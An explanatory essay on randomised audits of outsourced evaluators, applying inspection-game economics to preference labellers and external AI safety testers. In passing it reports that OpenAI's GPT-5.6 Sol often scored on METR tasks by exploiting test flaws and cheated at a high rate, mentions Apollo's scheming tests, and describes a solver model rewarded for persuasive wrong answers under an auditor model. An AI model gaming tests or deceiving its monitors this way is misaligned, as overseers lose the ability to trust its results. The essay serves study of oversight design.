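# Randomised audits of outsourced evaluators when the quality of their work is hard to verify

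## Outsourced evaluators and the difficulty of checking them

Many organisations pay outsiders to judge things they cannot easily judge themselves. One way to keep the outsiders careful is a randomised audit, in which someone checks a random sample of their work and makes their pay or future business depend on the result. This is straightforward when a check settles whether the work was good, but in the two cases below, both from the AI industry, a check often cannot settle that.

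The first is a purchase of data by the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assembled 40,476 comparisons between chatbot answers. For each comparison, several people read a conversation and two possible replies, marked which reply was better and by how much, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. Developers use such preference labels to train chatbots to give answers that people like. NVIDIA did not manage the labellers itself. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied those for general, scientific and programming questions, and another firm, Translated, supplied those for languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries took part. A careful labeller had to read about 6,000 characters on average before choosing. A buyer in NVIDIA's position receives the choice and the reason, but does not see whether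 the labeller read past the opening lines.

The other case is a safety test. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and gave outside groups early access to it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran the model on a set of software tasks. Apollo Research tested it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a running list of results, reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. A reader cannot judge from that statement how thoroughly Apollo tested the model.

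The labeller and the safety tester are both *evaluators*, outsiders who do the judging. The *client* pays them. The *principal* needs the judgement to be right and can check it, and is not always the client. An *audit* is a check on the evaluator's work, so a second team re-examining Apollo's testing of a model would be carrying out an audit, but Apollo's testing itself is not one.

### Three ways in which quality is hard to verify

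Checking an evaluator's work sometimes takes as much effort as doing it, even when anyone who looks can find the right answer. Bohren and Kravitz (2016) model online piecework of this kind in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*. A worker sorts pictures into trees and flowers, and whoever checks a picture has to look at it just as the worker did. By contrast, verifying a computer program can take much less work than writing it. In their example, a website hires people to screen uploaded images, looking at an image takes two cents' worth of effort, and 95% of the images are acceptable. A worker who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time, and the site can find the bad 5% only by having someone else look at the images.

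Preference labels are similar, but more expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human label costs about $1.30, based on the labour bill of a 2022 project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost of 10 to 70 cents per comparison, with labelling times from ten seconds to five minutes. At $1.30 each, 10,000 labels cost $13,000, and having other people redo them all would cost another $13,000. Redoing 500 would cost $650, and this saving is usually the main reason to check only a sample.

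Checking is also difficult because competent people disagree. Banerjee and colleagues had two people label the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers and the same 50 pairs of summaries. The two agreed on 80% of the answer pairs and 60% of the summary pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half the pairs, and on 30 or more of the 50 about one time in ten, so the agreement on summaries is hard to distinguish from chance. Both labellers had co-written the paper and had good reason to take care. A buyer who saw the same disagreement between two hired labellers might well suspect one of them of not reading the text.

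Wang and colleagues ran into this ambiguity on a large scale. They collected at least three labels for every comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if even those lay far apart, reasoning that either the question was too subjective or the labellers had missed something important. Only the second is the labellers' fault, and the labels alone do not show which happened. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that many labels record no real preference, because people will answer questions on which they have no view. Deciding whose work to trust can also change what counts as the right answer. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

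Safety testers face this problem too. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often scored by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. An auditor who reran the same tasks with equal care but used a different scoring rule could get a very different number.

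Finally, the truth may come out late or never. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train on a mixture of data from many sources, some of it machine-made, so the finished model's performance does not reveal which labeller was careless. Verdicts on catastrophic risk are even harder to check. If no catastrophe follows, the verdict may have been right, or the model may have been dangerous but happened not to cause one. A tester who wrote "no evidence of higher risk" after an afternoon's work would therefore usually have the same track record as one who spent a month on it.

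### Credence goods and moral hazard

Economists studied this problem long before anyone sold preference labels. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, gave the name *credence goods* to those whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, at least without paying for more information. The standard examples are repairs and medical treatment, where neither a good nor a bad outcome proves how good the work was. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, observes that new brake shoes work just as well even if the old ones did not need replacing, and that a patient feels no different after losing a healthy appendix. Emons also notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

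Because mechanics sell repairs as well as diagnoses, they have a reason to report faults that don't exist. Evaluators such as labellers and safety testers sell only the diagnosis, and they are more often tempted to skip the checking.

This temptation is a case of *moral hazard*, in which one party chooses how much effort to make and another bears the consequences but cannot see the choice. Liu and colleagues describe labelling in these terms. The company cannot observe how committed a labeller is and can examine only a sample of the labels. In one version of their model, a labeller either weighs the two answers properly or picks one at random. Picking at random takes no effort and, when there is a right answer, still finds it half the time.

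Hiring through a middleman adds a layer between a project and its evaluators. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of judgements on conversations that mix text and images, used a labelling firm to run the whole process, so its researchers never dealt with the labellers. They supplied detailed guidelines and paid above the industry average to attract qualified people. Better pay may well bring in better labellers, but it gives them a reason to stay careful only if somebody checks the work and careless work puts the pay at risk. What an evaluator can lose is also limited. Bohren and Kravitz assume that withholding wages is the worst an online employer can do, since a worker who faces a fine can disappear from the platform.

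### Why the check has to be random

Suppose a buyer always checks the first hundred labels in a batch. Labellers soon learn this, take care over the first hundred and hurry through the rest. The audit then finds excellent work, but that result holds only for the first hundred labels. A reviewer who always re-examines the same chapter of a safety report creates the same incentive. Checking everything would prevent this, but it would double the bill if each check costs as much as the original work.

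A random audit prevents the labeller from predicting which labels will be checked. If the buyer checks one label in twenty, chosen at random after the work is submitted, every label has the same chance of being checked. The buyer can announce the rate, as long as the selection stays secret until it is too late to redo the work. Random selection also lets the buyer estimate the error rate of the whole batch, which checking only the first hundred labels would not. If 50 labels out of a random 500 are wrong, the buyer can infer that roughly 10% of the batch is wrong, give or take about three percentage points.

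Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, can be used to analyse how often the buyer should check. The analysis starts from the observation that neither the buyer nor the labellers will stick to a fixed habit. If labellers are always careful, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so the buyer is tempted to stop. Once the buyer stops, labellers save effort by being careless. Audits are then worth paying for again, so the buyer resumes them and the labellers go back to being careful.

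Both sides can escape this circle by choosing their actions at random. A *mixed strategy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, such as auditing any given label with a probability of 5%. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium of this game, audits are just frequent enough that a labeller does equally well by being careful or careless, and careless work is just common enough that an audit is worth its cost. Individual labellers need not choose at random for each label, because a large workforce in which a certain share of people are careless looks the same to the buyer. Some careless work remains in this equilibrium, and a short formula gives its rate. A buyer can do better if it has *commitment*, the ability to bind itself to keep auditing even when it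 expects to find nothing.

All of this assumes that an audit shows whether the work was careful. It may not when two conscientious people disagree on two summaries in five. Such an audit will sometimes fail a careful labeller and will often pass a careless one, so it is much less clear what the threat of one achieves.

### Who wants the right answer

Bad labels hurt the firm that buys them. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used set of human preferences did substantially worse than models trained on another, and the usual cleaning steps did not close the gap. A buyer of labels is therefore both client and principal. It may be unwilling to pay for audits, or bad at them, but it has no reason to want inaccurate labels.

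A developer that commissions a safety test may prefer good news, whereas a buyer of labels has no comparable wish. An alarming result can delay a release and embarrass the company, while much of the harm from a wrongly reassuring one would fall on other people. The developer is the client, but the principal is someone else, perhaps a regulator acting for the public. Developers do also have reasons to want the truth, since a dangerous product can ruin its maker.

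The fee is only part of this. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. Every such tester also needs access, which the developer controls. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The approved post still reported that the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up, so OpenAI's review did not block all unfavourable findings. It is harder to establish whether testers soften their findings in order to be asked back.

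The effect of an audit depends on what the client running it wants. If the client wants the truth, the audit rewards careful work. A client that wants reassurance could instead check every unwelcome finding line by line and accept the welcome ones with little scrutiny, which would teach its evaluators to attend to whether a finding is welcome rather than whether it is correct.

### Rival answers

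There are several rival proposals for keeping such evaluators careful. One is to audit very rarely but attach so large a loss to failing an audit that even a small chance of failing is enough to deter carelessness. Another is to hide *known-answer tests*, cases the principal already has the right answers to, among the ordinary work. A third, *peer prediction*, requires no known answers and pays evaluators according to how their reports relate to those of other evaluators. The last is to change who selects and pays the evaluator, on the view that no checking scheme will produce honest work for a client that does not want it.

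## The inspection game and why some careless work remains

Game theorists first worked out how to ration surprise checks for use in arms-control treaties. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. The inspected government can arrange its violations so that the sample is likely to miss them, whereas ordinary sampling theory treats the items as a fixed population containing some proportion of bad ones.

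Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, restate the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can search on only some of a run of days. The smuggler knows how many searches there will be, sees each one happen, and chooses a day to act or does not act. In the smallest case, there are two days and one search, and we assume the smuggler loses as much if caught as he gains if he succeeds. Under the general solution in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector then searches on the first day with probability one third. The smuggler acts on the first day with the same probability, and always acts on the second day if the search is already over. Contraband gets through four times in nine, and the inspector catches it once in nine. Much of the smuggler's success comes from seeing that the search is over. An evaluator who knows that this month's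 audits are finished is in the same position, so a principal has good reason not to disclose how many remain.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys four decades of such models, which had by then spread from arms control to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. It treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the person being inspected can manipulate the data.

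### Four outcomes and two equations

A much smaller game, covering one piece of work, is enough for outsourced evaluation. The evaluator chooses whether to do the work carefully or carelessly, and the principal chooses whether to audit it. The principal chooses after the work is done but without knowing how much effort the evaluator made, so the two choices are effectively simultaneous. For now, assume that an audit always reveals careless work and lets the principal avoid all the harm it would have done.

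Four numbers describe the game:

- e = $20, the effort that careful work costs the evaluator
- S = $100, the stake, which the evaluator loses if an audit finds careless work
- c = $10, the cost of an audit to the principal
- B = $200, the loss that the principal avoids by catching careless work

The table gives each side's losses, leaving out the fee.

| | Principal audits | Principal does not audit |
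|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is careful | Evaluator loses $20, principal loses $10 | Evaluator loses $20, principal loses nothing |
| Evaluator is careless | Evaluator loses $100, principal loses $10 | Evaluator loses nothing, principal loses $200 |

The table shows that, whatever the two sides choose, one of them would gain by switching. If the evaluator is careful, the principal saves $10 by not auditing. If the principal does not audit, the evaluator saves $20 by being careless. If the evaluator is careless, the principal saves $190 by auditing. If the principal audits, the evaluator saves $80 by being careful. So the game has no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, meaning one in which each side picks an action and sticks to it.

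This holds only if the stake is larger than the cost of effort and an audit costs less than the harm. If the stake were $15, the evaluator would be careless even if the principal audited everything. If an audit cost $250, the principal would never audit, so the evaluator would have no reason to take care.

Now let the principal audit with probability q. Careful work costs the evaluator $20 for certain, and careless work costs $100 with probability q. The evaluator is indifferent between them when

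qS = e, so q = e/S = 20/100 = 20%.

Every evaluator would be careless at an audit rate of 19%, where carelessness has an expected cost of $19, and careful at 21%.

The principal's rate of auditing has to be worthwhile too. Let x be the probability that the work is careless. An audit costs $10 for certain, and skipping it costs $200 with probability x. The principal is indifferent when

xB = c, so x = c/B = 10/200 = 5%.

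If only 4% of the work were careless, skipping an audit would cost $8 on average, less than an audit would, and the principal would stop auditing. At 6%, skipping would cost $12 and the principal would audit everything. Only the pair q = 20% and x = 5% gives neither side a reason to change.

The second equation includes nothing about the evaluator, so it does not describe how lazy evaluators are. The audit rate, in turn, depends only on what the evaluator stands to gain and lose. People may not respond to a change of one percentage point in either direction as sharply as the equations assume, and later experiments tested this.

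In equilibrium, the principal also saves nothing by auditing only a sample, because the careless work it misses does as much harm as the skipped audits would have cost. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, it audits 200, at a cost of $2,000. Fifty pieces are careless, and the audits catch ten of them. The other 40 do $200 of harm each, or $8,000 in all. The total is $10,000, the same as the cost of auditing all 1,000. The totals match because a principal that is indifferent between auditing and not auditing must expect to lose $10 a piece either way. Commitment matters because a principal that could bind itself to auditing 21% of the work would pay $2,100 and have no careless work.

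### The penalty paradox

Raising the stake reduces the auditing needed but not the share of careless work. If failing an audit now costs the evaluator $200, the audit rate needed to keep evaluators indifferent falls to 20/200, or 10%. The careless rate is still 10/200, or 5%, because the stake does not appear in that equation. The results for every 1,000 pieces of work are as follows.

| Stake | Audits | Careless pieces | Caught | Accepted unnoticed |
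|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| $200 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Doubling the stake doesn't change how careless the evaluators are, but slightly more of their careless work gets through. The $1,000 the principal saves on audits is offset by an additional $1,000 lost to bad work.

Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), using the example of speeding drivers and traffic police, and titled a follow-up article *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). A driver's chance of meeting a patrol depends on how people drive, because the police respond to it, whereas the chance of rain does not depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a reasoning opponent like the weather the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. A higher fine would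 reduce speeding if the police patrolled at a fixed rate. But once drivers slow down, patrols catch fewer speeders and the police cut them back. Drivers then speed up again until patrols are just worth their cost, which happens at the old rate of speeding.

The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behaviour. Suppose clearer instructions cut the effort cost of careful labelling from $20 to $10. The audit rate falls to 10% and the careless rate stays at 5%. Tsebelis also applies the argument to managers and subordinates, and concludes that managers should raise rewards and penalties to save on monitoring rather than to reduce misconduct. Reducing misconduct requires changing the monitor's payoffs. For example, a tool that cut the cost of an audit from $10 to $5 would lower the careless rate to 2.5%.

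Tsebelis's evidence is weaker than the algebra. It is mainly that empirical studies disagree on whether harsher penalties deter crime, and that a 1978 review by Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences found the evidence for deterrence insufficient. But even a real deterrent effect could be hard to detect, because places with a lot of crime tend to adopt harsher penalties. Tsebelis recognises this difficulty, but it means the mixed findings do little to favour one theory over the other.

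### Which objections survive

Critics have undermined the stronger claim, that raising the stake has no effect on carelessness, much more than the weaker one, that some carelessness always remains when the principal decides afresh each time whether to audit.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the paradox disappears if the policy-maker first announces a policy and then sticks to it. Tsebelis had argued in 1989 that the order of moves made no difference, because if the police patrolled more often than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending altogether and the police would then want to patrol less. This shows only that the police would be tempted to cut patrols. A principal that had signed a contract for audits of 21% of the work could be just as tempted to cut them and still have to pay for them. Hirshleifer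 and Rasmusen's objection therefore stands, and both claims apply only to principals without commitment.

In *Crime and Punishment*, an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued for a repeated game instead of a one-shot game. For an evaluator, repetition mostly increases the stake, since a failed audit can now lose the evaluator years of future work, and in the basic game a larger stake changes only the audit rate. Repetition matters more on the principal's side. A principal with many contracts ahead of it may keep auditing careful evaluators to protect its reputation for auditing, and that reputation can partly substitute for a binding contract.

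The paradox also requires that the principal gain nothing from the penalty. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a game in which the inspector keeps the fine. Catching careless work is then worth B + S to the principal, so with audits that always detect it the careless rate becomes

x = c/(B + S).

In the running example, this rate is 10/300, or 3.3%. Doubling the stake reduces it to 10/400, or 2.5%, so the penalty deters careless work, but no stake is large enough to reduce the rate to zero.

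An employer that refuses to pay for bad work is in much the same position. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) includes a conventional version in which the employer saves the worker's wage by catching them shirking, and gains nothing else. The worker shirks with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the wage. If an inspection costs $10, a worker paid $100 shirks 10% of the time, and one paid $200 shirks 5% of the time.

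So the paradox should be weakest for a company that buys labels and withholds payment for bad ones, although this also gives the company a motive to reject good work. The paradox fits better when a regulator audits a safety tester, because the tester mainly stands to lose its reputation and future clients, neither of which goes to the regulator.

The other main objection, from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, is that even when both sides move at once, the paradox holds only if they choose between separate options rather than from a continuous range, and only if the changes in payoffs are small enough. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two further models, one with several strategies and one in which neither side has full information about the other, and got the original result in both.

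In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Franckx (2002) models people who choose among several levels of spending on compliance, each with its own fine. The enforcement agency can neither commit itself to an inspection rate nor keep the fines. Fines affect which two levels people alternate between, but not how often they choose each one, which depends on the costs and benefits of inspection. A small change in the fines therefore leaves behaviour unchanged, but a large one can move people to a different pair of levels.

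Suppose a labeller has three options. Reading both answers in full costs $20 of effort, skimming them costs $8, and clicking at random costs nothing. Catching a random label still saves the buyer $200, but catching a skimmed one saves only $50, since skimmed labels are often right. An audit costs $10 and reveals which option the labeller chose.

- If the labeller loses $100 for either kind of carelessness, the choice is between reading in full and clicking at random. Skimming saves too little effort to be worth the same risk. The buyer audits 20% of the labels, and 5% of them are random.
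- If the penalty for random clicking rises to $150, the audit rate drops to about 13%, and 5% of the labels are still random.
- If it rises to $200, random clicking no longer pays and labellers alternate between reading in full and skimming. The buyer audits 12% of the labels, and labellers skim 20% of them.

The switch comes at a penalty of about $167. Above that, random labels disappear, so the large penalty does change what labellers do, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen said it could. But there are now four times as many careless labels as before, each doing a quarter of the harm, so the buyer's total loss per label is still $10. Franckx confirms the weaker claim that no fine is large enough to make people comply all the time. This is a serious problem for a principal that relies on penalties alone.

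Tsebelis's more general point about opponents who react has held up better than the claim about penalties. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that it had withstood many commentaries. It still influences how economists model policing. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, for example, officers and thieves both choose their locations at random, so the chance of an arrest depends on their choices and is not fixed in advance.

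### A solver and an auditor in AI training

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same game between two AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a closer check. Fees and penalties are replaced by training rewards, which make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned them. The solver gets an extra benefit, Ω, from giving a persuasive wrong answer. This benefit corresponds to the effort that a careless labeller saves.

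In equilibrium, the auditor checks an answer with probability

Ω/(r_A − r_M),

where r_A is the solver's reward when a check finds the answer sound and r_M is its reward, usually a negative one, when a check finds it bad. The solver misbehaves with probability

(r_audit + r_fp)/(r_catch + r_fp).

Here r_audit is the cost of a check, r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, and r_fp is its penalty for challenging a sound one. If r_fp is zero, these two formulas are the same as e/S and c/B, with different symbols. The penalty for challenging sound answers raises the careless rate because it discourages auditing. In the running example, charging the auditor $10 each time it checked careful work would raise the rate from 5% to about 9.5%.

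Agarwal and colleagues also point out that this equilibrium is not, in general, stable. Neither side has a reason to leave it, but if they start elsewhere and adjust gradually, they may never reach it. Suppose careless work rises to 6%. Auditing is then worthwhile, so the audit rate climbs above 20%, and evaluators respond by taking more care. The careless rate keeps falling past 5% because the audit rate is still above 20%. Auditing is then no longer worthwhile, so the audit rate falls below 20% and careless work increases again.

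Tsebelis argued that people who switch to whichever option is currently better for them would reach the same equilibrium. The equilibrium may well describe the average over a cycle of such switching, but a principal that looked at figures for a single month could find much more or much less careless work than 5%.

Agarwal and colleagues propose to keep changing the rewards while the models learn. A controlling program picks one of eight sets of rewards, lets the solver and auditor train under it for a while, and then measures how good the results are for the principal. It uses that measurement in choosing the next set. The goal is to hold the two models near a point where the answers are sound and the auditor hardly ever needs to check them, even though that point is not an equilibrium.

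Agarwal and colleagues tried this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with seven billion parameters. The solver either writes code or declines to answer. The auditor reads the code and may write a single test designed to make it fail. At the start, the solver submitted wrong code in 61.9% of attempts at problems held back from training, counting refusals as attempts. With changing rewards this fell to 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the 59.8% achieved by the best comparison method. The comparison methods included two sets of fixed rewards and training the solver alone. Agarwal and colleagues call these errors hallucinations.

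The result comes from one training run per method, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other problems. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, a solver trained with a fixed reward for correct answers handed in wrong code 84% of the time. The solver trained with changing rewards did so 57% of the time, but it also declined much more often and solved fewer tasks.

An organisation could copy part of this method by paying its audit staff a bonus for each piece of careless work they find. This would make auditing more attractive to them and so lower the careless rate, at least if they could not earn the bonus by condemning careful work. The rest of the method is harder to copy. The controlling program had a good measure of how each set of rewards was working, because it could run the solver's code against correct tests. A buyer of preference labels would have to adjust its rewards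 based on audits that may themselves be wrong.

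## The case for rare checks with large stakes

The penalty paradox applies to a principal that decides each time whether to audit. If the principal can commit in advance to an audit rate, a larger stake lets it deter careless work with fewer audits, and in the simplest models it needs hardly any.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) makes the best-known argument of this kind. In Becker's model, a government chooses the probability of conviction and the punishment that minimise the sum of the harm from crime, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. To an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so a 2% chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing $100. But the 2% chance is cheaper, because convictions take police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to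 another. The government should therefore push the probability towards zero and raise the fine to match.

In the running example, careful work costs the evaluator $20 and an audit costs the principal $10. The principal needs an audit rate just above the one shown for each stake.

| Stake | Audit rate | Audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | $2.00 |
| $1,000 | 2% | $0.20 |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | $0.02 |

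Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this way of thinking to Jeremy Bentham's work of 1789. Economists largely neglected the subject until Becker, who added that the government also chooses how likely it is to catch people.

The argument is stronger still for people who dislike risk, since a small chance of a large loss deters them more than a likelier, smaller loss with the same average. It is weaker for people who enjoy risk, and for them the best probability of being caught is well above zero. Becker thought criminals enjoyed risk. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States had found that the likelihood of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the sentence did. Most evaluators probably dislike risk, because a labeller who lives on piecework or a firm with salaries to pay can't easily absorb a large loss.

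Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A buyer could be just as reluctant to end a $100,000 contract over one bad label. If evaluators expect this, the penalty in the contract deters them less than its full size would. The buyer therefore has to commit to the penalty as well as to the audit rate.

### Announcing the audit rate first

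Maschler (1966) worked out what an inspector gains by committing to a probability of inspection. As von Stengel describes it, the inspector announces the probability and lets a device like a roulette wheel decide each case. The other side can verify the probability but can't predict the result. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership* because the inspector moves first and the other side responds.

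Suppose the principal in the running example commits to auditing 21% of jobs. Evaluators then take care, so the principal's only expense is the audits, at 0.21 × $10, or $2.10 a job. In the equilibrium without commitment, it loses $10 a job: $2 for audits and $8 from careless work that goes unnoticed. Evaluators are no worse off under commitment, since they bear an average cost of $20 in both cases.

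| Committed audit rate | Evaluators' work | Audit cost per job | Harm per job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Careless | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 19% | Careless | $1.90 | $162 | $163.90 |
| 21% | Careful | $2.10 | $0 | $2.10 |
| 50% | Careful | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 100% | Careful | $10 | $0 | $10 |

At an audit rate of exactly 20%, evaluators do equally well whether or not they comply. Von Stengel assumes they comply, because the inspector could make them do so by raising the rate a tiny amount. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes instead that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the principal. It studies applicants who may lie to obtain a loan or a welfare benefit. In one example, applicants do better by lying until the audit rate reaches 25%. The principal's payoff is 0.25 at that rate and almost 1.875 just above it. There is no exact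 best rate, because any rate above 25% could be lowered slightly and still deter lying, but the principal can get as close to 1.875 as it likes.

A principal that does not know the exact threshold should err on the high side. In the running example, an audit rate ten percentage points too high wastes $1 a job, while a rate one point too low costs more than $160. If effort costs varied between $10 and $40, a rate of 41% would keep every evaluator careful for $4.10 a job. Committing to any rate above the threshold and below 100% costs less than the equilibrium without commitment.

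Commitment works less well when the inspector has a fixed number of searches and the other side can count them. Suppose now that the inspector in the customs game with two days and one search only wants to keep contraband out and gains nothing from an arrest. Without commitment, contraband gets through half the time. An inspector who commits to searching on the first day with a probability just above one third can persuade the smuggler to wait. But the smuggler still acts on the second day if the search has been used, so contraband gets through about a third of the time. A principal can avoid this by giving every job the same chance of an audit, however many audits it has already made. Von Stengel similarly suggests that arms-control treaties could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of their number.

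Das and colleagues also confirm Becker's point about penalties when the principal can commit to an audit policy in advance. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour, so a larger penalty never leaves the principal worse off. But auditing isn't always worthwhile. In some of their simulations, most applicants qualify for the highest payment, and the principal does better to let the others lie than to pay for enough audits to stop them.

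### Why random audits beat a fixed rule

Economists reached a similar conclusion about private information. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a borrower who knows how well a business has done and a lender who must pay to find out. If the lender has to follow a fixed rule about which reports to check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower repays a set amount, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower reports being unable to pay. Townsend also showed that checking such reports at random can be better. Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) shows that the best scheme generally uses random audits and rewards people when an audit confirms their report.

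Suppose a labelling firm learns whether a batch of work is easy or hard. The buyer has agreed to pay $1,000 for an easy batch and $5,000 for a hard one, and pays nothing if it catches the firm lying. Auditing slightly more than 80% of the batches reported as hard is enough to keep the firm honest. If it lied about an easy batch, it would have less than a 20% chance of collecting $5,000, so on average it would earn less than the $1,000 it would get for telling the truth.

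If the buyer rewards work that passes an audit, it needs even fewer audits. Suppose it pays $2,000 for a hard batch that it does not audit and $8,000 for one that an audit confirms. If it audits half of them, an honest firm still receives $5,000 on average. A lying firm is paid only for the batches that are not audited, so it averages $1,000 and gains nothing by lying. The buyer could make the reward larger and the audits rarer, but the firm's income would become less predictable. If the firm dislikes risk, it will want extra pay to accept this, and at some point the extra pay will exceed the saving on audits.

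### When the fee is the only stake

Becker's argument needs a stake that can grow as audits become rarer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. For an online labeller who can leave the platform, the most the principal can take may be the unpaid fee, an example of *limited liability*. The principal can still raise the stake by raising the fee, but it must then pay the higher fee to every careful evaluator, whereas a fine costs careful evaluators nothing.

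Suppose the principal pays a fee w unless an audit finds careless work, and audits with probability q. A careful evaluator gets w − e. A careless one gets w with probability 1 − q. The evaluator takes care if

w − e ≥ (1 − q)w, which means w ≥ e/q.

The lowest fee that works is therefore e/q. Adding the expected cost of the audit gives the principal's total cost,

e/q + cq.

The first term falls as audits become more frequent and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −e/q² + c, to zero gives

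q = √(e/c),

or 100% if the square root is greater than one. With an effort cost of $20 and an audit cost of $80, the best rate is √(20/80), or 50%.

| Audit rate | Fee | Audit cost per job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $8 | $208 |
| 25% | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| 50% | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| 100% | $20 | $80 | $100 |

At the best audit rate, the evaluator receives $40 for $20 worth of effort. Economists call the extra $20 a *rent*. It gives the evaluator a reason to stay honest, but having to pay it is also why very rare audits no longer save money.

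When checking a preference label takes as much effort as making it, e and c are about equal, and under the square-root rule the principal should check every label. Sampling saves money under this contract only if an audit costs more than the effort it is meant to protect. In the running example, an audit costs $10, so the principal should audit every job and pay $30 in all. If the evaluator had another $80 to lose besides a $20 fee, auditing just over 20% of jobs would be enough, and the total would be about $22.

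Future work can provide some of that extra stake, but only if it pays more than the effort it requires. An evaluator who earns $20 for every $20 of effort loses nothing when the client stops hiring them. The client may therefore have to pay that surplus, or rent, in later fees instead of in the current one. The evaluator's reputation with other clients is a cheaper stake for this client, because the other clients pay the rent.

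The principal can also pay only for work that it audits and finds sound. If it audits 1% of jobs and pays $2,000 for each one that passes, a careful evaluator earns $20 a job on average and a careless one earns nothing. Audits cost $80 each, so the total is $20.80 a job, compared with $80 under the best ordinary fee. The drawback is that the evaluator's income is risky. Someone who did 1,000 jobs would expect ten payments, but about one time in fifteen would receive five or fewer and so earn at most half the value of the effort.

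Grouping jobs together is less extreme. Suppose the evaluator does ten jobs for a single fee of $200, and the principal audits one at random and pays nothing if that job was done carelessly. Skimping on one job saves $20 of effort but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $200, so the evaluator gains nothing on average. Skimping on all ten saves $200 but is certain to lose the fee. With a fee slightly above $200 and one $80 audit, the ten jobs cost about $280, or $28 each. This contract needs far fewer audits than the ordinary one because an evaluator who is careless on one job also risks the pay for the other nine.

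Bohren and Kravitz give an example from rock music. Van Halen's contract with concert venues had hundreds of items, one of which banned brown M&M's backstage, under penalty of forfeiting the show. The singer, David Lee Roth, explained that if he saw a brown one, he had the whole production checked, because a venue that had missed that clause might also have missed one about the stage equipment.

### Two cents an image

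Bohren and Kravitz combine these ideas in their model of the image-screening website, where looking at an image costs 2 cents of effort and 95% of images are acceptable. To check a worker, the site sends the same image to a second worker and compares the two answers. The model assumes that anyone who looks sees the right answer, so a mismatch means that at least one of the two workers did not look.

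If the site could fine workers, it could follow Becker's advice. It could pay 2 cents an image, send 1% of images to a second worker, and fine a worker about $40 for a mismatch. A worker who approved every image without looking would be caught on average once in 2,000 images, so the expected fines would just offset the effort saved.

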